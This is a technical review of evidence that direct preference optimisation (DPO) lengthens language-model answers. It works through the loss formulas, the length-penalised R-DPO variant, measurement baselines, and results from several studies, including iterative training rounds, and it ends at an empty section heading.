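# Empirical evidence that DPO training inflates response length

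## What is direct preference optimisation, and how is length inflation measured?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between answers, called preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, a chosen answer that a human annotator or another model preferred, and a rejected answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way of training a chatbot on such comparisons.

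Models often write longer answers after DPO, in some experiments about twice as long as the answers in the training data, even though the chosen answers in those data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Length inflation is the growth in the mean length of a model's answers over preference training, compared with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. It matters because the people and models who judge answers tend to favour long ones, so a model can score higher just by writing more, and it takes some care to distinguish this from real improvement.

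### The older pipeline

RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take a model trained to predict text from a large corpus and train it further on good example answers. The resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and annotators pick the better one. Developers use these picks to train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, assumes that annotators pick answer A over answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked. If A's reward is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance.

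Reinforcement learning comes last. An algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples fresh answers from the model, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the model to maximise

mean reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model).

The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from it. It is the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, averaged over answers the trained model writes. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. The setting β controls how strongly training penalises movement away from the reference model, so a small β allows more of it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, and without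 the penalty the trained model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token (a word or a piece of one). A model that writes longer answers therefore accumulates more KL divergence, even if it diverges no further at any single token.

### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective and removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective has an exact solution: the best possible model gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one. Z is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Taking logs and rearranging, however, expresses the reward in terms of the model:

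r(answer) = β log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) ) + β log Z,

where π is the probability under the best model and π_ref the probability under the reference model. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, the score that DPO assigns to an answer, now with π standing for the model in training:

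implicit reward = β log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) ),

and the loss for one preference pair is

DPO loss = −log σ( implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected ).

Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens the procedure to supervised learning because the preference data train the language model directly, without a reward model. The formula also has no KL term. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the reference model in the denominator imposes the KL constraint implicitly.

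Suppose that partway through training the log-ratio for the chosen answer is +4, meaning the model now assigns it about 55 times the probability that the reference model does, and the log-ratio for the rejected answer is −6. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.6, so the margin is 1.0 and the loss is −log σ(1.0) = −log 0.73, or about 0.31. At the start of training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69. The pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−margin), which has fallen from 0.50 to 0.27. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by only a small margin.

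A smaller β requires a larger gap between the log-ratios to produce the same margin. A margin of 1.0 requires a gap of 2 when β is 0.5, 10 when β is 0.1, and 20 when β is 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and length studies tend to use values in about this range.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so −10 and −20 would give the same 0.31 as +4 and −6, even though with −10 and −20 the model has become less likely to write either answer. The standard procedure computes everything on the fixed answers in the dataset, and the model generates none of its own during training. An experimenter therefore has to sample answers separately to measure how long they have become.

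### A version with a length penalty

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a variant, length-regularised DPO (R-DPO). They subtracted a penalty of α per token from the reward in the original objective and repeated the algebra, which gives

R-DPO loss = −log σ( implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected + α(|chosen| − |rejected|) ),

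where the bars denote length in tokens. The sign can look wrong, since a penalty on length turns up as a bonus for pairs whose chosen answer is longer. But the bonus sits inside the preference probability that the model is trying to fit. When the chosen answer is longer, the length term already accounts for part of the preference, the loss is lower, and the model has less left to learn from the pair. Take the pair from the example above, set α to 0.01 and let the chosen answer be 40 tokens longer than the rejected one. The quantity inside σ rises from 1.0 to 1.4 and the gradient weight drops from 0.27 to 0.20. If the chosen answer were instead 40 tokens shorter, the weight would rise to 0.35. Training thus leans towards the cases in which the shorter answer won.

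In studying length inflation, R-DPO is mainly useful as a control condition. An experimenter can hold the data, the starting model and β fixed, change only α, and see which effects of ordinary DPO disappear along with the extra length. The control is imperfect because down-weighting pairs with long chosen answers also down-weights whatever else was good about those answers. Park and colleagues also report the penalty strength α inconsistently for the win-rate runs on summarisation, giving 0.2 and 0.5 in the text but 0.02 and 0.05 in the appendix. The smaller values look right, since the paper's length histograms for the same task use 0.05.

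### Longer than what?

Any claim of inflation needs a baseline, and there are three candidates: the SFT model, the chosen answers and the rejected answers.

The SFT model is the best baseline for measuring change. If the SFT and DPO models answer the same prompts under the same settings, any difference beyond sampling noise comes from preference training. The comparison does not show whether the data justified the change. If an SFT model's answers average 50 tokens and the chosen answers in the preference data average 80, the model's average might well rise to 80 after DPO, and that would be ordinary learning from the examples.

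Comparing a model's answers with the chosen answers tests whether the model writes at much greater length than the data it was trained to prefer. This comparison alone cannot show that DPO caused the excess, because the SFT model may already have written longer answers than those in the data. This is less of a concern for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), a dataset widely used in this literature. No SFT model was available for HH, so Rafailov and colleagues made one by training a base model on the chosen answers, and its answers should start out at about the same length. Any comparison with the data is also imprecise, because the averages for the data may cover a whole dataset while the averages for the model cover a few hundred held-out prompts, and some prompts call for longer answers.

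The length of the rejected answers is useful mainly for comparison with the chosen ones. The data length gap is the mean length of the chosen answers minus the mean length of the rejected answers, and if it is wide, growth in response length is unsurprising. A model whose answers are longer than the rejected ones may only have learned to write like the chosen ones, so that result shows little on its own. An explanation is needed when the model's answers are much longer than both and the gap between them is small. Park and colleagues made all of these comparisons, using length histograms to compare DPO answers with the chosen and rejected answers, and then with answers from the SFT and R-DPO models.

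### Units, caps and averages

Studies measure response length in tokens, words or characters, which are not interchangeable. Even token counts for the same text can differ between models, because each model family splits text into tokens in its own way. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a framework for testing preference-training methods with simulated annotators, reports that answers averaged 278 characters before PPO and "637 tokens" after it. The second figure must be in characters, because the study capped answers at 300 tokens and its appendix lists the figure as characters. Answers therefore grew 2.3-fold, but reading the figure as tokens, at four characters each, would suggest about ninefold growth.

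Experimenters set a maximum length for each answer, and the software cuts off anything beyond it, which hides part of the growth. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) limited answers to 256 tokens when comparing models before and after PPO. On questions from the technical forum Stack Exchange, the mean length after training was 257 tokens, so essentially every answer had hit the limit, and how long the answers would have become without it is unknown. Park and colleagues set their maximum at 512 tokens, which leaves more room, at least for summaries and short dialogue turns.

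A model's mean response length can also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, including the special token that ends an answer. Park and colleagues sampled at 1.0, Singhal and colleagues at 0.9, and Dubois and colleagues at 0.7 for most methods. Comparing models within a study is fair as long as the temperature stays the same, but comparing absolute lengths across studies is much less reliable.

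Measured length inflation also depends on whether a study reports the mean or the median. Answer lengths have a long right tail, so a few very long answers can raise the mean without changing the typical answer. If 10 out of 100 answers failed to stop and ran to a 512-token cap, while the rest stayed at 60 tokens, the mean would rise from 60 to 105 and the median would stay at 60. In the HH statistics that Park and colleagues report, chosen answers have a mean of 79.6 tokens and a median of 57. The data length gap there is 3.9 tokens by the means and 6 by the medians. Lengths vary far less in Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of short summaries of forum posts, where the chosen summaries have a mean of 37.9 tokens and a median of 36. A study that reports only the mean cannot distinguish a model that has become wordier in general from one that occasionally produces a very long answer.

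### Win rates and model judges

Most of these studies measure quality by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer. The baseline may be another model's answer or, as in the HH experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the chosen answer from the test data. The judge is usually a strong language model given a short written instruction, and the order of the two answers is randomised because judges can favour a position. Such judges are cheap and agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, but both can favour longer answers. Dubois and colleagues found that human annotators preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and their simulated annotators 64%. The wording of the instruction can also change which model wins. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries with PPO summaries, human raters preferred DPO 58% of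 the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time when the instruction asked for concision and 47% when it did not. The researchers noted that under the plainer instruction GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The summarisation instruction that Park and colleagues reproduce is the plainer one, so their win rates may reflect the same preference. Length-controlled win rates, which estimate the result for answers of equal length, are one attempt to correct for this.

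### The precedent in reinforcement learning

Researchers had observed length growth in RLHF before anyone studied it closely in DPO. Besides the rise under PPO, Dubois and colleagues found that sampling 16 answers from the SFT model and keeping the one with the highest reward doubled the average length, to about 570 characters, so the reward model already tended to score longer answers higher. Singhal and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three datasets and saw mean length rise from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (general questions), from 203 to a capped 257 on Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD (synthetic dialogues). Their main finding was that models trained with a reward based only on closeness to a target length did about as well as models trained with the learned reward. The length-only models beat the SFT model in 56% of simulated comparisons on WebGPT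 and 64% on RLCD, against 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO. A judge preference for longer answers cannot fully explain these wins, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers on WebGPT produced longer text than length-only training (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. In an appendix, they also ran DPO on the three datasets, and mean length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 68 on RLCD, a smaller rise than PPO's each time.

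## How much longer are the answers than those in the preference data?

Park and colleagues carried out the first study devoted to length in DPO. They trained some copies of the open model Pythia 2.8B on HH dialogues and others on TL;DR summaries, a dataset of about 92,000 preference pairs. By default, DPO training made one pass over the data and updated all of the model's weights. The researchers set β to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5, sampled 256 answers per model on held-out prompts, and plotted histograms of the sampled answers' lengths beside those of the chosen and rejected answers in the preference data.

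### Twice as long as what?

Park and colleagues say the DPO answers are twice as long on average. They seem to mean twice as long as the answers in the preference data, because the statement appears beneath the histograms, straight after they note that both datasets slightly favour longer answers. In a separate analysis of a dialogue run at β = 0.1, they use the SFT model as the baseline and find that answers became almost twice as long within the first tenth of an epoch. The two statements agree if the SFT model's answers are about as long as the chosen answers it was trained on.

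Taking "twice" at face value and measuring from the chosen answers gives these figures, in tokens:

| | HH dialogue | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Mean chosen answer | 79.6 | 37.9 |
| Mean rejected answer | 75.7 | 35.2 |
| Data length gap | 3.9 (5%) | 2.7 (8%) |
| Twice the chosen mean | about 159 | about 76 |
| Excess over the chosen mean | about 80 | about 38 |
| Excess divided by gap | about 20 | about 14 |

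A model that had learned only to match the chosen answers would have stopped at about 80 tokens in dialogue and 38 in summaries.

The ratios in the last row are rough because "twice" is a rounded figure for models trained at three values of β, whose answers differ in length, and because the gap is a small difference between two much larger averages. If we use medians instead of means and assume the median also doubled, the dialogue ratio falls to about 10 and the summary ratio rises to 18. If "twice" refers to the rejected answers, the ratios are 18 and 12. We can therefore conclude only that the excess is roughly ten times the gap or more.

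*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) independently confirms the gap in HH. It reports a mean of about 956 characters for chosen answers and 940 for rejected ones, with medians of 739 and 716. These totals are too large for 80-token answers, so they probably include the earlier turns of each conversation, which are the same in both versions and don't affect the difference. The 16-character difference in means is about 4 tokens at four characters per token, which matches the 3.9 that Park and colleagues found. The paper also concludes that length alone cannot effectively distinguish chosen from rejected answers. This is consistent with the standard deviation of HH answer lengths, which is about 74 tokens, nearly twenty times the gap.

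Relative gaps of this size also occur in newer data with much longer answers. *PIKA* (2025) introduced synthetic preference data in which a reward model picks the best of five candidate answers to each prompt. Across 5,000 prompts, the chosen answers average 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5%. The reward model picked the longest candidate 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and the study concludes that length is not the dominant factor in its decisions. That may well be true of the reward model, but a model trained on the pairs could still learn to write much longer answers. The relative gap in HH is smaller, and answers still roughly doubled in length after training on it.

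### The effect of β

Average length rose on both datasets as β fell. Park and colleagues expected this, since a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, examined that movement token by token. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-written answers scored by GPT-4, with β ranging from 0.1 down to 0.005. Smaller values left more tokens with probabilities far from the reference model's, and at 0.005 one model degenerated altogether. Above 0.005, lowering β often improved results. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday instructions, one model had its best length-controlled win rate at 0.01 and the other at 0.02. Both values are lower than any Park and colleagues tried, so developers have a reason to use settings that might make answers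 even longer, if the trend in the Pythia sweep continues.

A lower β lets training change the model more, but it does not have to make answers longer. With the length penalty, models trained at β = 0.05 wrote answers about as long on average as ordinary DPO models at β = 0.5, yet had a significantly higher KL divergence from the reference model (and higher win rates). KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a higher divergence at the same length means that the model had changed more per token. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between KL divergence and length overall.

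### Lengths outside the range of the data

A model can raise its mean length by writing long answers more often, even if none of them are longer than those it trained on. HH contains many long answers, and an answer of 159 tokens is only about one standard deviation longer than the average chosen answer in that dataset.

Summaries vary much less in length. The chosen ones have a standard deviation of 13.9 tokens, so a 76-token summary is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 12% of the chosen summaries can be that long, whatever the shape of the distribution, and the true share is probably far smaller. A model whose summaries average 76 tokens is therefore writing mostly at lengths that are rare in its training data. Park and colleagues also concluded from the histograms that, on both datasets, the DPO models wrote many answers whose lengths were well out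 of distribution.

Answers longer than any in the preference data matter more than the shift in the mean, because the training pairs can't teach the model about them directly. Within the range of the data, long answers won some pairs and lost others, and the loss reflects both. But annotators never had the chance to reject a 300-token summary, for example, so nothing in the loss directly discourages one. The probability of such an answer is a by-product of what the model learned from much shorter ones.

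Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, report an extreme case from a variant of DPO that reverses the preference in some pairs. Training lowered the probability of many reference answers, including the special token that ends them, and the model began to repeat itself endlessly. They fixed this by leaving the end token out of the loss. Ordinary DPO does not reverse pairs, so the case is little evidence of how often ordinary DPO produces endless answers, but it illustrates how far a model can exceed the answer lengths in its data once the end token becomes less likely.

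### How close R-DPO stays to the SFT model

Park and colleagues also trained R-DPO models for the histograms, with α = 0.01 for dialogue and α = 0.05 for summaries. Average length still rose slightly above the SFT model's, but the length distributions stayed much closer to that model's, and answers with far out-of-distribution lengths disappeared. These models differed from ordinary DPO only in α, so training on these pairs does not have to double the length of the answers.

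The penalty has its main effect on pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, and the data contain many of these in both directions. At the average length difference in HH, it shifts the quantity inside σ by only 0.04 (0.01 × 3.9). For a pair whose answers differ by one standard deviation, the shift is about 0.7 on either dataset (0.01 × 74 for dialogue, 0.05 × 13.9 for summaries). At the start of training, this gives a pair in which the shorter answer won about twice the weight of a pair in which the longer one won. Although α is five times larger for summaries, the penalty is about equally strong on both datasets once the spread of lengths is taken into account.

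In one sample dialogue, a user who is thinking of renting a removal van asks whether anyone can drive one. The SFT model answered "No." The DPO model, at β = 0.1, wrote about 120 words, including a suggestion to buy the driver's manual on Amazon and a remark about plastic packaging. The R-DPO model wrote 40 words on licences and driving experience. Park and colleagues selected their samples from cases in which GPT-4 preferred only the R-DPO answer to the one in the dataset, so this example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

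### A much smaller effect on Phi-2

In an appendix, Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on UltraFeedback. Each prompt in that dataset has four AI-written answers. The chosen answer is the one GPT-4 scored highest, and the rejected answer is picked at random from the other three. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, they ran DPO with β = 0.1 and α set to 0 or 0.05. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

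On MT-Bench, the SFT model's answers averaged 252 tokens, the DPO model's 276 and the R-DPO model's 269. DPO added only 24 tokens, or 9%, while the score rose from 5.92 to 6.48. R-DPO scored 6.50.

β cannot explain the contrast with Pythia, because dialogue answers had almost doubled at the same value of 0.1. Several other things differed:

- The Phi-2 SFT model already wrote answers about three times as long as those in HH, so an equal number of extra tokens would be a much smaller percentage. This is only part of the explanation, since 24 tokens is also well below the 80 or so in dialogue.
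- MT-Bench questions do not come from UltraFeedback, whereas the Pythia models answered held-out prompts from the dataset they had trained on. Many MT-Bench questions ask for a calculation, some code or a fact from a passage, and such answers have a natural end.
- MT-Bench's standard settings use sampling temperatures between 0 and 0.7, against 1.0 for Pythia.
- The base model was different, and so were the preference pairs.

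Any of these could account for some of the difference, but the experiment changed all of them at once, so it cannot show which ones did. The penalty's effect is also unclear, because the R-DPO model wrote slightly more than the DPO model in the first turn (295 tokens against 292) and less only in the second (243 against 260).

### How far the main figures can be trusted

The evidence for the doubling comes from one small model and two datasets. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and say they do not know how the effect depends on model size, capability or data quality. They report exact mean lengths only for Phi-2. For the Pythia models, they mostly use histograms and phrases such as "almost twice".

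A sample of 256 answers is large enough to establish a doubling in length. If the model's answers vary in length about as much as those in HH, the standard error of the mean is about 5 tokens. Even if they varied twice as much, an excess of 80 tokens would be far larger than the sampling error. But 5 tokens is more than the length gap in the data, so the "mild increase" under R-DPO in dialogue could be close to zero or several times that gap.

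Some other reported settings also conflict, besides the two versions of α for the summarisation win-rate runs. Park and colleagues give α = 0.1 for the dialogue run they followed through training, which is ten times the highest value in their dialogue sweep, and α = 0.05 for the sample dialogues. They also refer twice to runs at β = 0.01, which is not among the values they list and is probably a slip for 0.1. They name one version of GPT-4 as the judge beside the win-rate plots and a later one in the appendix. The errors in α and β matter more here because they make it uncertain which lengths belong to which settings, whereas the confusion over the judge affects only win rates.

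The description of the baseline is also inconsistent. According to the appendix, all models in the main experiments had their supervised fine-tuning on TL;DR. If that included the dialogue models, "twice as long as the SFT model" would be a comparison with a summariser. But the SFT model's sample dialogues read like ordinary chatbot replies, so the statement most likely applies only to the summarisation models.

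### Measurements on other data

Other teams have found smaller increases than this. In the three DPO runs by Singhal and colleagues, answers grew by between 15% and 64%.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct by updating all its weights and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They ran DPO three times on each model and measured answers to 300 held-out prompts. Mean length rose from 289 to 385 tokens (33%) for Qwen and from 310 to 378 tokens (22%) for Llama. The 95% intervals across runs were within 5 tokens either way, so the growth was much larger than the variation between runs.

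In MultiPref, however, long answers were clearly preferred. One answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other in 59% of judgments, and the longer answer won 73% of those. If the difference in length was similar whether the longer answer won or lost, and the remaining judgments favoured neither side, the chosen answers would be longer than the rejected ones by at least a tenth of the average answer's length. Growth of 22% to 33% is at most about three times that gap, compared with ten times or more for Pythia. This rough estimate suggests that more of the growth has an obvious source in the data for MultiPref than for Pythia.

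A strong preference in the labels does not always carry over into the output. The MultiPref annotators favoured answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, about as strongly as they favoured long ones, with odds of 2.7 to 1 in both cases. Yet Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO raised the smaller model's rate of formatted answers by only 3.5 percentage points, which was within the variation between runs. The comparison with length is a little uneven, because only 26% of judgments compared a formatted answer with an unformatted one, so the model had fewer examples of the formatting preference to learn from.

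R-DPO kept answers close to the SFT model's length here too, at 311 tokens for the smaller model and 317 for the larger, but only after Ferrara and colleagues lowered α to 0.005. At 0.02, a value from the earlier literature, answers fell to 138 tokens, less than half the SFT length. This is unsurprising, because when answers run to about 300 tokens, a pair in which one is 50% longer than the other differs by more than 100 tokens, and α = 0.02 then shifts the quantity inside σ by more than 2. The Phi-2 result looks odd by comparison, because α was supposedly 0.05 and the answers were nearly as long, yet R-DPO shortened them by only 7 tokens. The data and models differ, but given the other discrepancies in α, the value that Park and colleagues report for Phi-2 may also be wrong.

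## When do answers lengthen during training, and does quality rise with them?

In dialogue, most of the growth came at the very start of training. Park and colleagues ran DPO on HH for two epochs (passes over the data) at β = 0.1 and tested checkpoints on the same prompts. Within the first tenth of an epoch, answers almost doubled in length and the win rate peaked. Length and KL divergence kept rising steadily over the rest of the run, but the win rate did not improve.

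In a second run, which used the R-DPO penalty, length barely changed, KL divergence rose slowly, and the win rate climbed throughout. After two epochs, the R-DPO model had a higher win rate than the ordinary DPO model, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Since R-DPO stayed near the SFT model's length, ordinary DPO must have finished at about twice that length or somewhat more. Its later rise in length was therefore small compared with the jump in the first tenth of an epoch.

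Much of the difference in KL divergence comes from length alone, since halving the length would halve the total even if both models had changed equally per token. A ratio of 40% suggests that the R-DPO model changed about four-fifths as much per token as the other model.

The penalty was probably weaker than the reported α = 0.1. When the answers in a pair differ in length by one standard deviation, α = 0.1 would initially give pairs where the shorter answer won about 1,600 times the weight of pairs where the longer one won, and answers would very likely have shrunk. At α = 0.01, the shorter-answer pairs would start with twice the weight.

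### Does a length-loving judge explain the early peak?

Rafailov and colleagues, as well as developers of open models, had already seen DPO reach its best performance on HH within a few hundred gradient steps. Park and colleagues attribute this early convergence to length. They argue that the model quickly learns to write more, GPT-4 rates the longer answers higher, and the model then fails to learn the subtler features of good answers. The length penalty removes this easy gain, so the model learns those features over a longer period.

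The R-DPO run is good evidence for part of this because its answers hardly grew, so the judge's bias toward longer answers cannot explain the steady rise in its win rate. The HH pairs must contain something useful that a 2.8-billion-parameter model can keep learning for two epochs, so ordinary DPO must have stopped improving for some reason other than exhausting the data.

But a preference for long answers explains the early jump in win rate better than the stall that followed. Answers kept getting longer after the win rate peaked, so if GPT-4 had kept rewarding extra length, the win rate should have kept rising. Perhaps extra length stops helping once an answer is clearly longer than the one it is compared with. Or the answers may have been getting worse in other ways, with the extra length hiding some of the decline.

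Several other things could produce or exaggerate an early peak:

- Over-optimisation could lower quality whether or not length changes. Scaling studies find quality peaking within an epoch at several model sizes. Ordinary DPO moved away from the reference model much faster than R-DPO, so it may have passed its best point early while R-DPO was still approaching its own. Comparing the two runs at equal KL divergence would test this.
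- The learning rate was still rising. Park and colleagues increased it linearly over the first 150 steps, with 128 pairs per step. HH has roughly 160,000 training pairs, so a tenth of an epoch is about 125 steps, and the larger updates that followed may have done some damage. If both runs used the same schedule, though, this cannot explain why only one of them stalled.
- As length grows, more answers hit the 512-token cap and stop mid-sentence, and a judge may mark them down.
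- With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a 90% interval of about 5 points either way. The highest of several noisy checkpoints will tend to look better than it is. Noise is a poorer explanation for the lack of any later improvement.

Park and colleagues compare the two models at the end of training, but a developer using ordinary DPO could stop at the early peak. Comparing the best checkpoint of each run would be fairer.

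A judge unaffected by answer length would help distinguish these explanations. If Park and colleagues are right, the early jump should shrink or disappear under such a judge, leaving a curve that is flat or rises slowly. If over-optimisation is the main cause, the peak should remain and the fall after it should be steeper than it is with GPT-4 as judge. The R-DPO curve should look much the same in either case, because R-DPO's answers stay about the same length.

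Length-controlled win rates only approximate such a judge. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval varies between 23% and 29% when only the length it is instructed to write changes. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be brief can leave out useful content. Still, a difference of a few points between checkpoints whose answers differ greatly in length would be hard to interpret. Having people compare answers of nearly equal length would be a cleaner test.

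### Length over repeated rounds

Iterative DPO runs for several rounds. In each round, the current model writes new answers, a labeller ranks them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. The labeller may be a separate reward model or the model itself.

This differs from a second epoch in ways that could make answers either longer or shorter. The training pairs now contain answers as long as the model's latest ones. Developers may also replace the reference model with the latest checkpoint, which lets the model move further from where it started. But the labeller now sees the model's overlong answers and can reject them, which the annotators of a fixed dataset could not do.

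Three studies from 2024 report answer lengths for each training round. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) started from OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Their first-round preference pairs came from Nectar, a dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4. In the next two rounds, the model wrote the answers and a reward model, Starling-RM-34B, ranked them. One run used ordinary DPO throughout, and the other added a length penalty with α = 0.02 from the second round.

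In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B score its own answers out of five, then trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring answer to each prompt. They began with supervised fine-tuning, so their three published models cover only two rounds of DPO.

The third study, *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), used iterative DPO as a baseline for a new method. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, ranked five answers that Mistral-7B-Instruct gave to each prompt, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst. The study also tested IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers.

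All the lengths below are mean characters per answer on AlpacaEval 2, with the change from the previous round in brackets.

| Run | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, no penalty | 1,376 | 2,058 (+50%) | – | about 5,600 |
| Liu and colleagues, penalty from round 2 | 1,376 | 2,058 (+50%) | 1,938 (−6%) | 2,045 (+6%) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1,092 | 1,552 (+42%) | 2,552 (+64%) | – |
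| *Self-Play Preference Optimization*, DPO | 1,676 | 1,723 (+3%) | 2,028 (+18%) | 2,189 (+8%) |
| *Self-Play Preference Optimization*, IPO | 1,676 | 1,693 (+1%) | 2,660 (+57%) | 2,760 (+4%) |

Growth clearly compounded in the first run. Answers lengthened by 50% in the first round and by an average of 65% per round over the last two, which together multiplied length by 2.7. Growth also accelerated for Yuan and colleagues, but their second DPO round used 6,942 pairs, compared with 3,964 in the first. Answers grew by about 9% per thousand pairs in the first round and 7% in the second, so the extra data could account for the acceleration.

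The PairRM runs don't show this pattern. In each, answer length had a larger increase in the second round, followed by a smaller one. The implementation also made a large difference. A model from the company Snorkel went through three rounds of DPO with the same starting model, prompts and labeller as the study's own DPO run. Its answers grew by 63%, to an average of 2,736 characters, compared with 31% growth in the study's run.

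A newer experiment also found slower growth after the first round. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) began with a Mistral 7B SFT model whose answers averaged 901 characters. DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs raised the average by 56%, to 1,409. They then ran four more rounds, each with 5,000 new prompts. With PairRM as the labeller, the average reached 1,709, or about 5% growth per round. With SPA, which uses the model's own implicit reward to label responses, it reached 2,412, or about 14% per round.

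Compounding is therefore possible but far from universal. Even where growth continues, two to four rounds are too few to tell whether answers would keep lengthening in proportion to their length or by a fixed number of characters per round.

### More training or new labels?

Each new round adds gradient steps as well as fresh answers and labels, so we can't identify the cause from the figures above alone. To separate these, Liu and colleagues trained for more epochs on only the first-round pairs. They found no significant gains after the first epoch, whereas new rounds raised the win rate considerably. The closest comparison for length is the two-epoch dialogue run, in which answers kept growing on fixed pairs but ended at only about twice the SFT length. The models and settings differ, but that run showed nothing like the 2.7-fold increase that came after the first round.

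Extra rounds do not have to lengthen answers. In the run with the length penalty, which used the same labeller and number of rounds, length stayed at about 2,000 characters. This run cannot show whether the growth without a penalty came from the reward model's preferences or from DPO itself, because the penalty would counteract both.

Best-of-n sampling, in which the labeller picks one answer out of several, gives some idea of how much each labeller favours length. When Starling-RM-34B picked the best of eight answers from the final penalised model, average length rose from 2,045 to 2,259 characters, or 10%. With 64 answers, the increase was 14%. The training pairs contained only two answers each, which would normally produce a smaller difference. A fairly mild preference for length thus accompanied growth of 65% per round, much as a 5% length gap in HH accompanied a doubling.

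Training on PairRM's choices made answers longer, even though the answers it chose were shorter than average. When it picked the best of 16 answers from the original Mistral model, average length fell from 1,676 to 1,529 characters. For the Snorkel model, it fell from 2,736 to 2,616. *Self-Play Preference Optimization* attributes IPO's long answers to a length bias in PairRM, but these results give that explanation little support. They are not conclusive, since different sampling settings could also change the lengths and the AlpacaEval prompts differ from those used in training.

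Experiments that change the labeller provide more direct evidence. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote about 200 characters more per answer than one trained on labels based only on the size of the model that produced each response. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, SPA's answers were about 700 characters longer than those from the PairRM run, although both started from the same DPO model. The PairRM run used a smaller β in these rounds (0.01, compared with 0.1 for SPA), which usually allows more growth, so the difference in β probably does not explain the result.

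Self-labelling does not always make answers much longer. Kim and colleagues' method, PFP, also takes its labels from the implicit reward, but it adds instructions about features such as clarity or conciseness and keeps their mix close to that in the original preference data. Its answers averaged 1,187 characters after four rounds, compared with 1,135 for a DPO model trained with such instructions and no further rounds. Growth in length seems to depend on the kinds of answers being labelled as well as on how the labeller ranks them.

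Length penalties also had mixed success. Adding R-DPO to the PairRM run reduced the final length only from 1,709 to 1,613 characters, removing about a third of the growth since the first DPO model. Subtracting a length penalty from the labeller's reward reduced it by 20 characters. The reduction from R-DPO may have been small partly because Kim and colleagues used α = 0.01, half the 0.02 that kept length steady for Liu and colleagues. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also used 0.02, introducing the penalty in the second round for one Mistral model and the third for another.

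A cleaner experiment would have the model write new answers every round but train only on pairs of nearly equal length. If answers still grew, a direct preference for length in the labels could not be the cause.

### Quality over repeated rounds

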